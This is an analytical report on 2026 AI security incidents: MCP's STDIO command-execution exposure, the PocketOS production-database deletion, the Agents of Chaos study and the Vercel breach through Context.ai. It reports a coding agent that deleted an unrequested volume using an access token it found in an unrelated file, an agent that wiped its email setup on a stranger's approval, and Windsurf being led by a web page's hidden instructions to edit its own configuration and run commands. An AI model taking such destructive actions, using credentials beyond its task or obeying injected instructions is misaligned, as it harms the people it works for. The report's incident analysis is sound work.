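This does little harm if the developer writes the configuration entry. The security company Penligent distinguishes a fixed launch template that developers have reviewed from a raw command that a user submits. An application that accepts raw commands lets whoever submits them run programs with the application's permissions and read any passwords or access tokens it holds.

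### Five ways in

OX's main statement and OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* both count four kinds of exposure, but only three appear on both lists. Together they make five:

| Way in | Examples | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration screen that accepts commands | LangFlow, LiteLLM | Nothing for LangFlow, a valid key for LiteLLM |
| A filter with gaps | Flowise, Upsonic | Access to the configuration settings |
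| A STDIO option missing from the screen but still active | DocsGPT, LettaAI | The ability to alter a request to the server |
| A coding assistant that edits its own configuration | Windsurf | A web page for the assistant to read |
| A public directory of MCP servers | Nine of the 11 that OX tried | A developer who installs the listing |

LangFlow, which IBM owns, lets people build AI workflows through a web interface. OX found more than 915 copies on the open internet, and a visitor could get a session token from one without logging in. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to different models.

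Windsurf was the only coding assistant that OX could attack without a click from the user. Hostile instructions on a web page led it to add a server to its own configuration, and it then ran the server's command. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot asked the user to allow the edit first.

Of these five routes, only the one through coding assistants depends on a model following the wrong instructions. In LangFlow or LiteLLM, a person submits a command and ordinary code runs it. That makes a complete repair possible, much as it was for SQL injection. The developer can write a fixed set of launch commands and have users choose among them by name. OX and the maintainers disagree about who should make that repair.

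### What 150 million and 200,000 count

Both of OX's headline figures are its own estimates. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing security product for agents, attributes about 73 million of the downloads to MCP's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, another toolkit. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python SDK, so a single installation can add to the total twice. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and the count includes applications whose commands no outsider can change.

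The figure of 200,000 exposed instances is an extrapolation. OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX scaled this up to 200,000, or about 27 for every server it found, but doesn't explain the ratio. OX wrote "up to" 200,000 instances, but TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* reports more than 200,000 public servers. OX's direct evidence is that it ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which shows that real companies had made this mistake but not how many.

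### What Anthropic said and what has changed

OX's research began in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* traces it to a feature that let developers configure their own STDIO server in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and LangFlow four days later. LangFlow's maintainers didn't directly acknowledge the report until 18 March.

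According to VentureBeat, "expected" was the only word Anthropic explicitly put on record. flyingpenguin quotes a longer reply from OX's full report, in which Anthropic said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." If OX, Anthropic's critic, reproduced that reply accurately, "secure default" was Anthropic's own phrase.

OX also says, in a paraphrase, that Anthropic made developers responsible for sanitising input, which means checking it and removing anything dangerous. The closest direct quotation comes from LangChain, whose toolkit passes commands to the same SDK. LangChain told OX that an application's author must validate untrusted input. Anthropic had issued no public statement by 1 May and didn't answer VentureBeat's questions.

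Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic added a note to the project's security file advising caution with STDIO adapters. OX said this "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, who heads AI at the company Reputation and otherwise sided with OX, told VentureBeat that the note was a meaningful step.

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, in December 2025, so MCP was no longer formally Anthropic's project when OX complained. But people still expected Anthropic to repair it. OX asked Anthropic for the change, Anthropic answered, and the press continued to describe the SDKs as Anthropic's.

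VentureBeat found no change to the protocol's design by 1 May. In July 2026 Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* said that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a local server with reduced permissions must enforce the isolation themselves. Under the policy, maintainers of one SDK should check whether the others share a reported flaw, and would consult the specification's maintainers if the flaw was in the specification itself. The protocol's Security Interest Group now lists two of OX's concerns among its topics: how clients can verify what they start, and how to isolate STDIO processes.

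### The case for leaving the design alone

STDIO exists to start programs. Anyone can write an MCP server in any language, so the SDK can't determine in advance which commands are legitimate. According to VentureBeat, the maintainers argue that anyone who can write the configuration file already has authority to run commands on that machine. Restricting the SDK to a few familiar commands would block legitimate servers, and an attacker could still put hostile code inside a program that one of those commands starts.

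Checking that a program is a genuine MCP server wouldn't help much either, because a hostile program can answer the opening message correctly and still steal files. The project's policy also says that a malicious server can already do what it likes "by virtue of being run".

In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of another security company, ARMO, argues that developers accept the same design in other tools. Jupyter, a notebook program that many data scientists use, reads a command from a configuration file and runs it. Npm, which installs JavaScript packages, can run a script from each package during installation. Git, which tracks changes to code, runs scripts called hooks from a folder on the developer's machine.

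Hirschberg compares the dispute to a 2024 Git vulnerability, which received a CVE because a hostile project could place a script in the hooks folder while a developer was copying the project. The flaw was considered to be that an outsider's input could reach the folder, not the folder itself. By the same reasoning, he blames LangFlow for letting strangers write MCP configurations, rather than the SDK for running them.

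Hirschberg's npm example supports the maintainers' case less well. In 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm used npm's installation scripts to spread through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg rates npm's protection as weak and notes that recent versions of pnpm, a rival installer, have stronger protection. A default can be common and still be bad, and pnpm shows that an installer can tighten it.

### The case for an upstream change

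OX argues that developers will never all add the check themselves, and that one change to the SDKs would protect their products. flyingpenguin counts ten official SDKs, one for each supported language, so the fix would take ten changes, and developers would have to install the new versions. That is still far fewer changes than if every application had to add its own check.

Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that the SDK should block arbitrary commands by default. Developers who needed them could set a flag with a plainly worded warning. His proposal largely answers the objection that restrictions would break the transport, because developers could still start any program. Existing applications would need an edit, and some would stop working until developers made it.

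An SDK receives a command as text, which doesn't show whether a developer or a stranger wrote it, so the SDK would have to require the flag for safe and unsafe uses alike. Many developers would probably set it once and forget about it. But the flag would put a warning on the line of code where the mistake happens, and reviewers could search for it.

OX also recommended a list of permitted commands, but its own tests are evidence against relying on one. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past this in one step because a permitted program could run other commands. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers can't secure the design by filtering. But the same list inside the SDK would have had the same gap, and the maintainers had warned of this.

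OX's best proposal is to have applications run only commands their developers defined in advance. Users would send the name of a server, never the command that starts it. An SDK could offer this as a new function alongside the old one, much as AWS introduced its safer metadata service without immediately removing the earlier version.

### What a competent developer could know and do

A developer who built a web form for adding MCP servers had good reason to see the danger. The field is named "command" in the SDK, and the documentation says the client launches a program. The security company Cantina notes that the MCP project's guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for consent and sandboxing. Flowise's developers evidently understood the risk, since they tried to filter commands.

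The warning may still have been easy to miss. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), which predates OX's report, is intended mainly for people who implement MCP's login procedures, people who operate servers, and security professionals. Someone adding a settings page to a chatbot might not think to look there. Bustan adds that developers increasingly have AI write this kind of code, and that both the AI and the developer may use the underlying library without questioning it.

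A developer who did see the danger could act without Anthropic's help. LiteLLM restricted the feature to administrators. A hosted service can disable STDIO on its servers as well as in its user interface, or run each customer's commands in a separate sandbox. OX Security accepts that a sandbox can protect other customers' data, though an intruder could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

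LangFlow's later record suggests that writing a filter is harder than recognising the need for one. IBM disclosed that LangFlow releases up to 1.10.0 did not validate MCP configurations that users uploaded as files. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) describes another flaw, published on 30 July, in which the list of dangerous settings in releases up to 1.10.1 omitted three. In a separate bulletin, IBM reported that logged-in attackers could get around a restriction in releases up to 1.10.3 and write MCP configurations for coding tools on the same machine. IBM was therefore still closing gaps after it had begun to check configurations.

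On this evidence, deciding who may configure a server is the application developer's job, because the SDK's maintainers can't know who a product's users are. The argument that the maintainers should do nothing is weaker. If IBM struggles to write a safe launcher, smaller projects will too. The maintainers could write and test one for everybody, as cloud providers do with multi-factor authentication.

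Coding assistants break the maintainers' assumption that whoever writes the configuration is authorized to run commands. One such assistant, Windsurf, wrote its own configuration after reading a stranger's web page. Hirschberg concedes that tools of this kind rely on a person reviewing the file first, and that AI agents have undermined that review. He recommends following direnv, a developer tool that asks for approval again after any change to a file.

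Cursor told OX that the user must click to accept an edit. But a user who sees only a request to change a file hasn't knowingly agreed to run a program. The assistant's maker is best placed to fix this, since it controls both what the assistant may edit and what the approval screen shows.

Directories need a different fix, because a developer who installs a hostile server has chosen to run it and would probably approve its command. Nine directories published OX's harmless test listing without a security review. GitHub rejected it, and SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* cites that rejection as proof that directories can check listings before publishing them.

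### Where the CVE numbers went

Unlike Microsoft with ShareLeak, the MCP maintainers didn't accept OX's finding as a flaw of their own, so the CVE numbers went to the products that used the design. Of the 17 product entries in OX's advisory, 12 have a CVE. LangFlow's entry has none, although VentureBeat includes LangFlow among the products that received them. LangFlow's CVE numbers came later, for the flaws that IBM disclosed.

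The advisory also lists five earlier CVEs of the same type that other researchers had reported. One was for MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. So the maintainers' position is at least consistent, since a product, even one of their own, can be at fault for exposing the launch function without the function itself being at fault.

The resulting records can be confusing, as LiteLLM's case shows. In LiteLLM's announcement, *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) call the problem "Command Injection via Anthropic's MCP SDK". MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623*, the official record, describes it as LiteLLM running commands without validation. But the record's vendor and product fields both read "n/a", so software that relies on those fields might not match the flaw to LiteLLM. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) shows that the record appeared on 15 July, three months after OX's disclosure.

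The severity is also in doubt. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, lists a score of 9.8 out of 10, which assumes that an attacker needs no account, but Dholakia and Jaffer say an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key.

Attackers have used a closely related flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) describes two LiteLLM functions for testing an MCP server before saving it. Both ran the supplied command for anyone with a valid key, whatever their role. By June, Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* (2026) listed the flaw as under active attack. According to the developer site tech-for-dev, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it on 9 June to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which sets federal agencies a deadline for repairs.

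An agency could meet that deadline by updating LiteLLM. If its own staff had written another application that passed commands from untrusted users to the same SDK, they would have had no CVE to prompt them to check it.

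## Agent autonomy: the deletion of PocketOS's production database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live production database while trying to fix a login problem in a test system. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Nobody attacked it, whereas the attacks on Copilot Studio, Agentforce and MCP all needed an outsider to send something hostile.

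Four companies were involved. PocketOS was the deployer. The agent, Cursor, came from an application developer of the same name and ran on Claude Opus 4.6 from the model provider Anthropic. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database, which made it the platform provider. Outsiders can easily mix these companies up. For example, the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", but Railway doesn't make it.

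### From a login error to an empty database

Most of the facts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published on X the next day. He gives this order of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it met a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
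3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send one delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. Railway's system ran the command immediately.
5. The volume held the production data and Railway's recent backups of it, so PocketOS lost access to both. The deletion took nine seconds.

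The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway confirms the main steps. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume that nobody had told it to delete. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* found no public statement from either company.

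### What came back, and when

Reports disagree on the date. Crane's post of 25 April dates the deletion to the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover any data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) therefore described the destruction as irretrievable. But on Sunday 26 April Railway restored the database from "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a datacentre. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once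 he and Crane were in touch.

Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had restored it "apparently in full". The Deep Dive says that a three-month gap remained, but that fits Saturday, when PocketOS was running on its old copy, better than Sunday. Railway's version is more credible because Crane, who had been attacking the company in public, confirmed the recovery and doesn't seem to have reported a gap. None of these accounts gives the time of the last disaster backup, so data from the final hours before the deletion may still be missing.

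OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours seems to be how long after the incident Crane wrote about it, not how long the outage lasted. His customers were already working from the old copy when he wrote, and the missing data came back about two days after the deletion.

The repair, which took half an hour, therefore didn't begin for two days, although Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes. According to Abdelwahab, the delete command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. That may be why nobody gave Crane an answer sooner.

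### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as an admission, "the agent on the record, in writing."

In *Bad Vibes*, a blog post attacking Crane, José Alvim (2026) objects that an agent can no more confess than "a beetle walking on a keyboard". The objection has a technical basis, because a model asked to explain an earlier action works from the transcript of the session and produces a likely continuation. Here the transcript contained a set of rules, a disastrous command and a question from the person the command had harmed. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of that transcript, whatever caused the model to choose the command. The Verge's *PocketOS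 maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advised caution about details that the chatbot supplied.

The rule that the agent's reply quotes at most length forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule as worded didn't cover the deletion, although the reply describes it as a breach.

Parts of the reply can still point investigators to facts they can check. The session log would show whether anybody asked for a deletion, and Railway's records would show the command. According to the reply, the agent also didn't check whether staging and production shared the volume. Some commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News assumed they did, though neither Crane nor Railway has said so plainly. If staging and production did share it, even a token limited to staging could have deleted the production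 data.

### Which failures caused the loss

Courts often use the "but for" test of causation, under which an act or failure is a cause if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Here the harm is that the rental firms had to work on Saturday without three months of records.

| Safeguard | Who could strengthen it | How it failed | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | Anthropic | The model chose a deletion nobody had requested | Yes |
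| Limits on destructive commands | Cursor | The command ran | Yes, if the software recognised the command |
| Token permissions | Railway | A token for managing domains could delete volumes | Yes, if Railway limited tokens by action |
| Confirmation step | Railway | The API had none | Only if the agent couldn't complete it |
| Delayed deletion | Railway | The dashboard had it but this API command didn't | Yes |
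| Backup placement | Railway | Deleting the volume removed its backups too | Mostly, if PocketOS could reach them |
| Token storage | PocketOS | The agent could read the file | Yes, unless it found another token |
| Customer's own backups | PocketOS | The newest was three months old | Mostly |

Some of these answers depend on which safeguard was missing. Crane complained that the API did not require confirmation. One commenter on Hacker News replied that the agent would have confirmed, and that if deletion had taken two commands, it would have looked up the second. Another had built APIs that first return a list of what a command would delete and a one-time code for confirming the deletion. An agent might stop after reading the list, or it might send the code. Only a check that the agent could not complete itself, such as a message to somebody's phone, would certainly have stopped it.

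The dispute over token permissions is also less simple than either side suggests. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that "the right scope existed", and lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project. A customer can restrict a project token to one environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. These limits control where a token works, however, and none of the listed tokens can only manage domains. Only a login system for outside apps offers finer permissions. Domains for a live service presumably belong to production, so even the narrowest ordinary token for the job might have been able to delete the production volume. Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment, but he seems to have been right that they couldn't be limited by action, which mattered more in this case.

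For Cursor, the test depends on facts that the company hasn't disclosed. The agent used curl, an ordinary program for sending web requests, so a filter would have had to detect the delete instruction inside the request. In a second post, which a commenter quotes on Hacker News, Crane says that the agent was in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. If Crane is right, Cursor let through a command that its product should have blocked however the model behaved. In his long post, he doesn't say that the mode was on, and one commenter accused him of lying about it.

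Despite these doubts, each of the four companies could have prevented the loss with at least one safeguard. The loss occurred only because all of the safeguards failed, so the test identifies several causes but doesn't show that any one was the main cause. Counting each company's failures wouldn't rank the companies either, because Railway has the most rows in the table partly as a result of listing delayed deletion and confirmation separately.

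### The case that PocketOS alone was responsible

Many people on Hacker News thought Crane was entirely at fault. The strongest argument for this view is that PocketOS could know things the other companies couldn't. Anthropic and Cursor couldn't know which Railway volume the rental firms depended on, and Railway couldn't know that a token for its API was in a file an agent could read. PocketOS chose to run the agent on a machine that held the token, and it could have checked the token's permissions before storing it.

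PocketOS also relied on the backups of its provider, Railway, and kept no recent copy of its own. Railway's documentation, which Crane himself quotes, stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Commenters cited the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies of data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off site. A daily copy with another company would have limited the loss to at most a day's bookings.

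On this view the AI hardly matters, because a faulty script or a thief with the same token could have deleted the same volume. It is also common knowledge that written rules don't reliably control a language model, so a company that relies on them has accepted the risk. The cloud matrix supports this view, because the customer is always responsible for its data, accounts and settings.

This argument is persuasive about the backups but weaker about everything else, because the customer could make choices only about what it could see. Railway had told customers that they could undo a deletion. By February 2026, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had announced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes. The post's sample code contains a path for immediate deletion, but a customer would have to read closely to learn that the grace period had exceptions. The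 post also blames accidental deletion on "the tools you use to interface with infrastructure" rather than on a lack of skill.

### Crane's case against Cursor and Railway

Crane argues that PocketOS did what the vendors recommend by paying for the most capable model and writing safety rules into its project. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems, and Cursor advises users to require human approval for privileged operations. A commenter on Hacker News said that customers have to trust vendors at some point, just as they trust Amazon's claims about how safely it stores files.

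Cursor also had some warning. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. The case is some evidence that Cursor could have foreseen this kind of failure, though a customer who had read about the case would have had the same warning.

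Crane thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on its platform. He says the screen for creating a token gave no warning that the token could delete volumes, and that customers had been asking for narrower permissions for years. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform through MCP.

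Railway accepted part of this. Abdelwahab conceded that the token screen didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Cooper, less conciliatory, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on a legacy endpoint, an old part of the API. The agent and the token belonged to the customer, but only Railway could update the endpoint.

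### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

A second rule assigns responsibility to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, which legal scholars call the least-cost avoider. Unlike the but-for test, this rule can be used to choose among several causes. But applying it requires knowing what prevention would have cost each party, and those costs are mostly unknown in this case.

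Whether Railway or its customers can prevent the loss more cheaply depends on how many customers are at risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that adding delayed deletion to its API would cost Railway $100,000, while keeping a nightly backup with another company would cost each customer $500 a year. For 50 customers, a year of backups would cost $25,000, less than Railway's change. For 10,000 customers, it would cost $5 million, and Railway could prevent the loss more cheaply. The two costs are equal at 200 customers.

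Delaying deletions made through its API was probably only a modest burden for Railway. It had already built the delay for its dashboard, and it announced the change to the API four days after PocketOS's database was deleted. Cooper said the improvements were already in development, which makes it harder to argue that Railway couldn't have seen the need for them. However, the delay means Railway has to store data for longer, and it may cause problems for customers whose automated scripts depend on immediate deletion or who must erase personal data promptly.

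How the rule applies also depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. Railway looks like the cheapest party to stop a single command from taking effect immediately, since one change protected everybody. PocketOS looks like the cheapest party to reduce the loss from three months of records to one day's, by keeping a separate copy. That copy would also have protected it if Railway's hardware had failed or Railway had closed its account, so only part of the copy's cost should be counted against this risk.

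A confirmation request that the agent can answer itself is easy to add but may prevent nothing. PocketOS could easily have moved the token out of the agent's reach, but only if somebody there remembered that the file existed and knew what the token could do. Railway knew what its tokens could do and could have shown a warning on the screen.

Anthropic could improve the judgement of every agent that uses its models, but the effort required is unknown and success is not guaranteed. Cursor could have required users to approve every request that carried a credential, with the usual risk that users stop reading what they approve. Cursor may have needed a new safeguard or only had to fix one it already sold, but it is hard to tell which without knowing how its existing limits worked. Whether PocketOS could recover its loss from any of these companies is a separate question of law and contract.

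### What Railway changed

Railway's API now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, and the customer can undo the deletion during that time. Railway also delays deleting the backups and says it will redesign the token screen. The 48-hour delay lets the customer recover the volume whether an agent, a script or an employee sent the command, provided that somebody notices in time.

Some of the other measures Abdelwahab describes would have helped less. "Guardrails", a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other staff, had only two policies at the time, both about public network access, so it would not have blocked a deletion. He also recommends Railway's MCP service, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because PocketOS's agent reached the API with a token it found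 in a file, and an agent that can read such a file doesn't have to use the safer service.

Railway's fix also doesn't protect people who use other hosts. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, described a developer whose agent, running the newer Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These reports show that the problem outlasted Opus 4.6, but not how common it is, because agents that work without incident don't make the news.

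### "Agents of Chaos"

Two months before the PocketOS incident, researchers had recorded agents causing damage in an experiment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had their own email accounts, storage and virtual machines, and could run commands without restrictions. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI assistants. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, and four on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper reports 11 main case studies and several attempts that didn't work.

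In the first case, a researcher named Natalie, who didn't own the agent, emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email. The agent, Ash, had no tool for deleting emails because its setup was incomplete. It eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved the reset twice, and Ash wiped its local email setup, which its owner, Chris, had to reinstall. The email with the password was still in the online mailbox.

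Unlike PocketOS's agent, Ash asked for approval, but from someone with no authority over the account. Several causes again meet the but-for test. Natalie pressed for the deletion, Chris's team gave Ash wide permissions without the small tool it needed, the model treated a stranger's consent as sufficient, and OpenClaw let it act on that consent. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when an agent has to choose between its owner's interests and a stranger's secret, and say they don't have an answer.

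The study can show that such failures are possible, since one documented example is enough. It can't show how often they happen, and the researchers say they weren't trying to estimate a rate. They invited people to break the agents, gave the agents unusually wide permissions and used software still in early development. The study also can't show whether Claude or Kimi is safer, because the two models ran in different groups and faced different requests.

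The team does describe one weakness that resembles what happened at PocketOS. The agents could send emails and run commands by themselves, but they didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and should be handed back to a person. A deployer can't safely assume that an agent will stop and ask, even if it is instructed to.

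## Supply chains: the Vercel breach through Context.ai

In the spring of 2026, an intruder got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, and read secrets that some of those businesses had stored there. The intruder got in with an access token from the servers of Context.ai, which made AI office software and did not have Vercel as a customer. In the PocketOS case, the agent found its access token in one of the company's own files.

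Nobody has reported that a model misbehaved during the breach, so it is a good test of how much of the difficulty with AI supply chains comes from AI itself.

### What an OAuth token does

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give one service access to their account on another without sharing their password, which would let the service do anything they can do. For example, when someone connects an AI assistant to their Google documents, the assistant sends them to Google, which lists the permissions the assistant requests. If they agree, Google gives the assistant a token, which it presents each time it asks for a document.

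*What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that Google issues an access token and a refresh token, and the app keeps both on its own server. The access token soon expires, but the app can use the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), such tokens keep working after a password change, and companies rarely review them. Someone who steals one doesn't need to log in, so multi-factor authentication doesn't stop them.

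### From one infected computer to customers' secrets

The companies' bulletins and Trend Micro's analysis give this sequence:

1. In about February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer and copied login details. The employee had reportedly downloaded scripts for cheating in the game Roblox.
2. In March the attacker entered Context.ai's systems on AWS and probably took OAuth tokens that belonged to users of its AI Office Suite, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).
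3. One token gave access to a Vercel employee's account on Google Workspace, which companies use for email and documents. The attacker took over that account.
4. The attacker used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems, as Vercel (2026) describes.
5. There the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services.

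The first step has the weakest support. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin, among other sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware. The fourth step is incomplete because Vercel hasn't disclosed exactly how the attacker got from a Google account into its internal systems.

Trend Micro also corrected its first account, in which it had dated the original compromise to June 2024 and written as though secrets across the whole platform were exposed. The corrected version puts about two months between infection and disclosure and limits the exposure to the teams whose access the attacker had compromised.

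### Two bulletins, two emphases

Both companies published statements on 19 April, and each was more forthcoming about the other's part than its own.

| | Vercel | Context.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between the companies | An employee used Context.ai's tool | Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one employee signed up with a work account |
| Permissions | Not discussed | The employee granted "Allow All", and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted it |
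| Discovery | Traced the breach to Context.ai | Stopped an intrusion in March, but learned of the token theft on 19 April, partly from Vercel |
| People affected | Some Vercel customers, and potentially hundreds of the tool's users at many organisations | Some users of its consumer product, none of its current enterprise installations |

The accounts are compatible. The "Allow All" claim comes from Context.ai, which had an interest in making it. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* repeats the claim but attributes it to Context.ai's statement, so it isn't independent confirmation. In its bulletin, Vercel doesn't dispute the claim.

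Even if the claim is true, the employee isn't solely to blame. Agarwal says the employee granted all the permissions the tool requested, but Context.ai had decided what to request. Vercel's administrators could have restricted which outside apps staff could connect to Google Workspace.

Someone who claimed a connection to ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, offered Vercel's source code, keys and about 580 employee records for sale on a forum, but the seller's identity remains unverified. According to Trend Micro, known members of the group denied involvement, and there was an alleged ransom demand of $2 million. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers, because they moved fast and knew Vercel well. A skilled team using ordinary scripts might have done the same.

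Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Many other developers build on those packages, so tampering could have done much more damage.

### Secrets that customers had not marked

Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which hid its value after they had saved it. The attacker read variables without that mark. Trend Micro says in one place that these variables were unencrypted, and in another that Rauch said Vercel encrypts all variables. Vercel's statement that the attacker decrypted them supports Rauch. The encryption didn't help because the attacker had reached systems that could undo it.

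A defender of Vercel could say this was the customers' mistake. The cloud matrix makes customers responsible for settings, and they knew which variables held passwords but hadn't used the safer option Vercel had given them.

But the option was off by default, and developers had to turn it on separately for every secret. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. Leaving this setting to customers is also harder to justify on the usual grounds that the provider can't tell what they intended, because a variable called STRIPE_SECRET_KEY almost certainly holds a secret. Vercel could have warned the developer, or hidden every value unless the developer chose otherwise. After the breach, Vercel promised "stronger defaults" without specifying them in its bulletin.

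Customers had to do much of the cleanup. Vercel told them to replace any exposed keys and warned that deleting a project wasn't enough, since a stolen key still works at the service that issued it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Customers could stop further theft by replacing keys, while better defaults might prevent another breach. Neither company's bulletin mentions compensation. Vercel found a few more affected accounts in later checks and closed the incident on 16 October 2026, six months after disclosing it.

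### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with. Further along the chain, it may not know who is involved or what data they exchange.

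Vercel's customers had no way of knowing which apps Vercel's employees had connected to their work accounts. One customer may have had an early sign of trouble. He reported that on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, OpenAI had warned him about a leaked key that, he said, had only ever existed in Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach at the time.

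Vercel was better placed to discover the connection. The employee may have connected the suite without telling anyone, but Google Workspace administrators can check which apps have access, and Vercel's bulletin advised other companies to check for Context.ai's app. Vercel probably knew less about its supply chain than it could have, because nobody had checked.

Context.ai knew in March that someone had broken into its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer and shut down the consumer product, but says it didn't learn until April that tokens had been stolen. Shutting down servers doesn't cancel a token that an attacker has already copied. Context.ai doesn't say whether it revoked its users' tokens in March as a precaution. Doing so might have stopped the attack on Vercel, depending on when in March the attacker first used the stolen token, but neither company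 gives the day.

Google had issued the tokens and could see which permissions each app held, but the theft would have been hard for it to spot because the attacker used a valid token within its permissions. PointGuard AI's *One AI Tool’s OAuth Grant Became a Vercel Data Heist* reports that Google removed Context.ai's Chrome extension on 27 March because it could read everything in a user's Google Drive. If so, Google had reason to examine Context.ai's other apps more than three weeks before Vercel's disclosure. But the post is weak evidence, and the extension may have been separate from the app whose token the attacker used.

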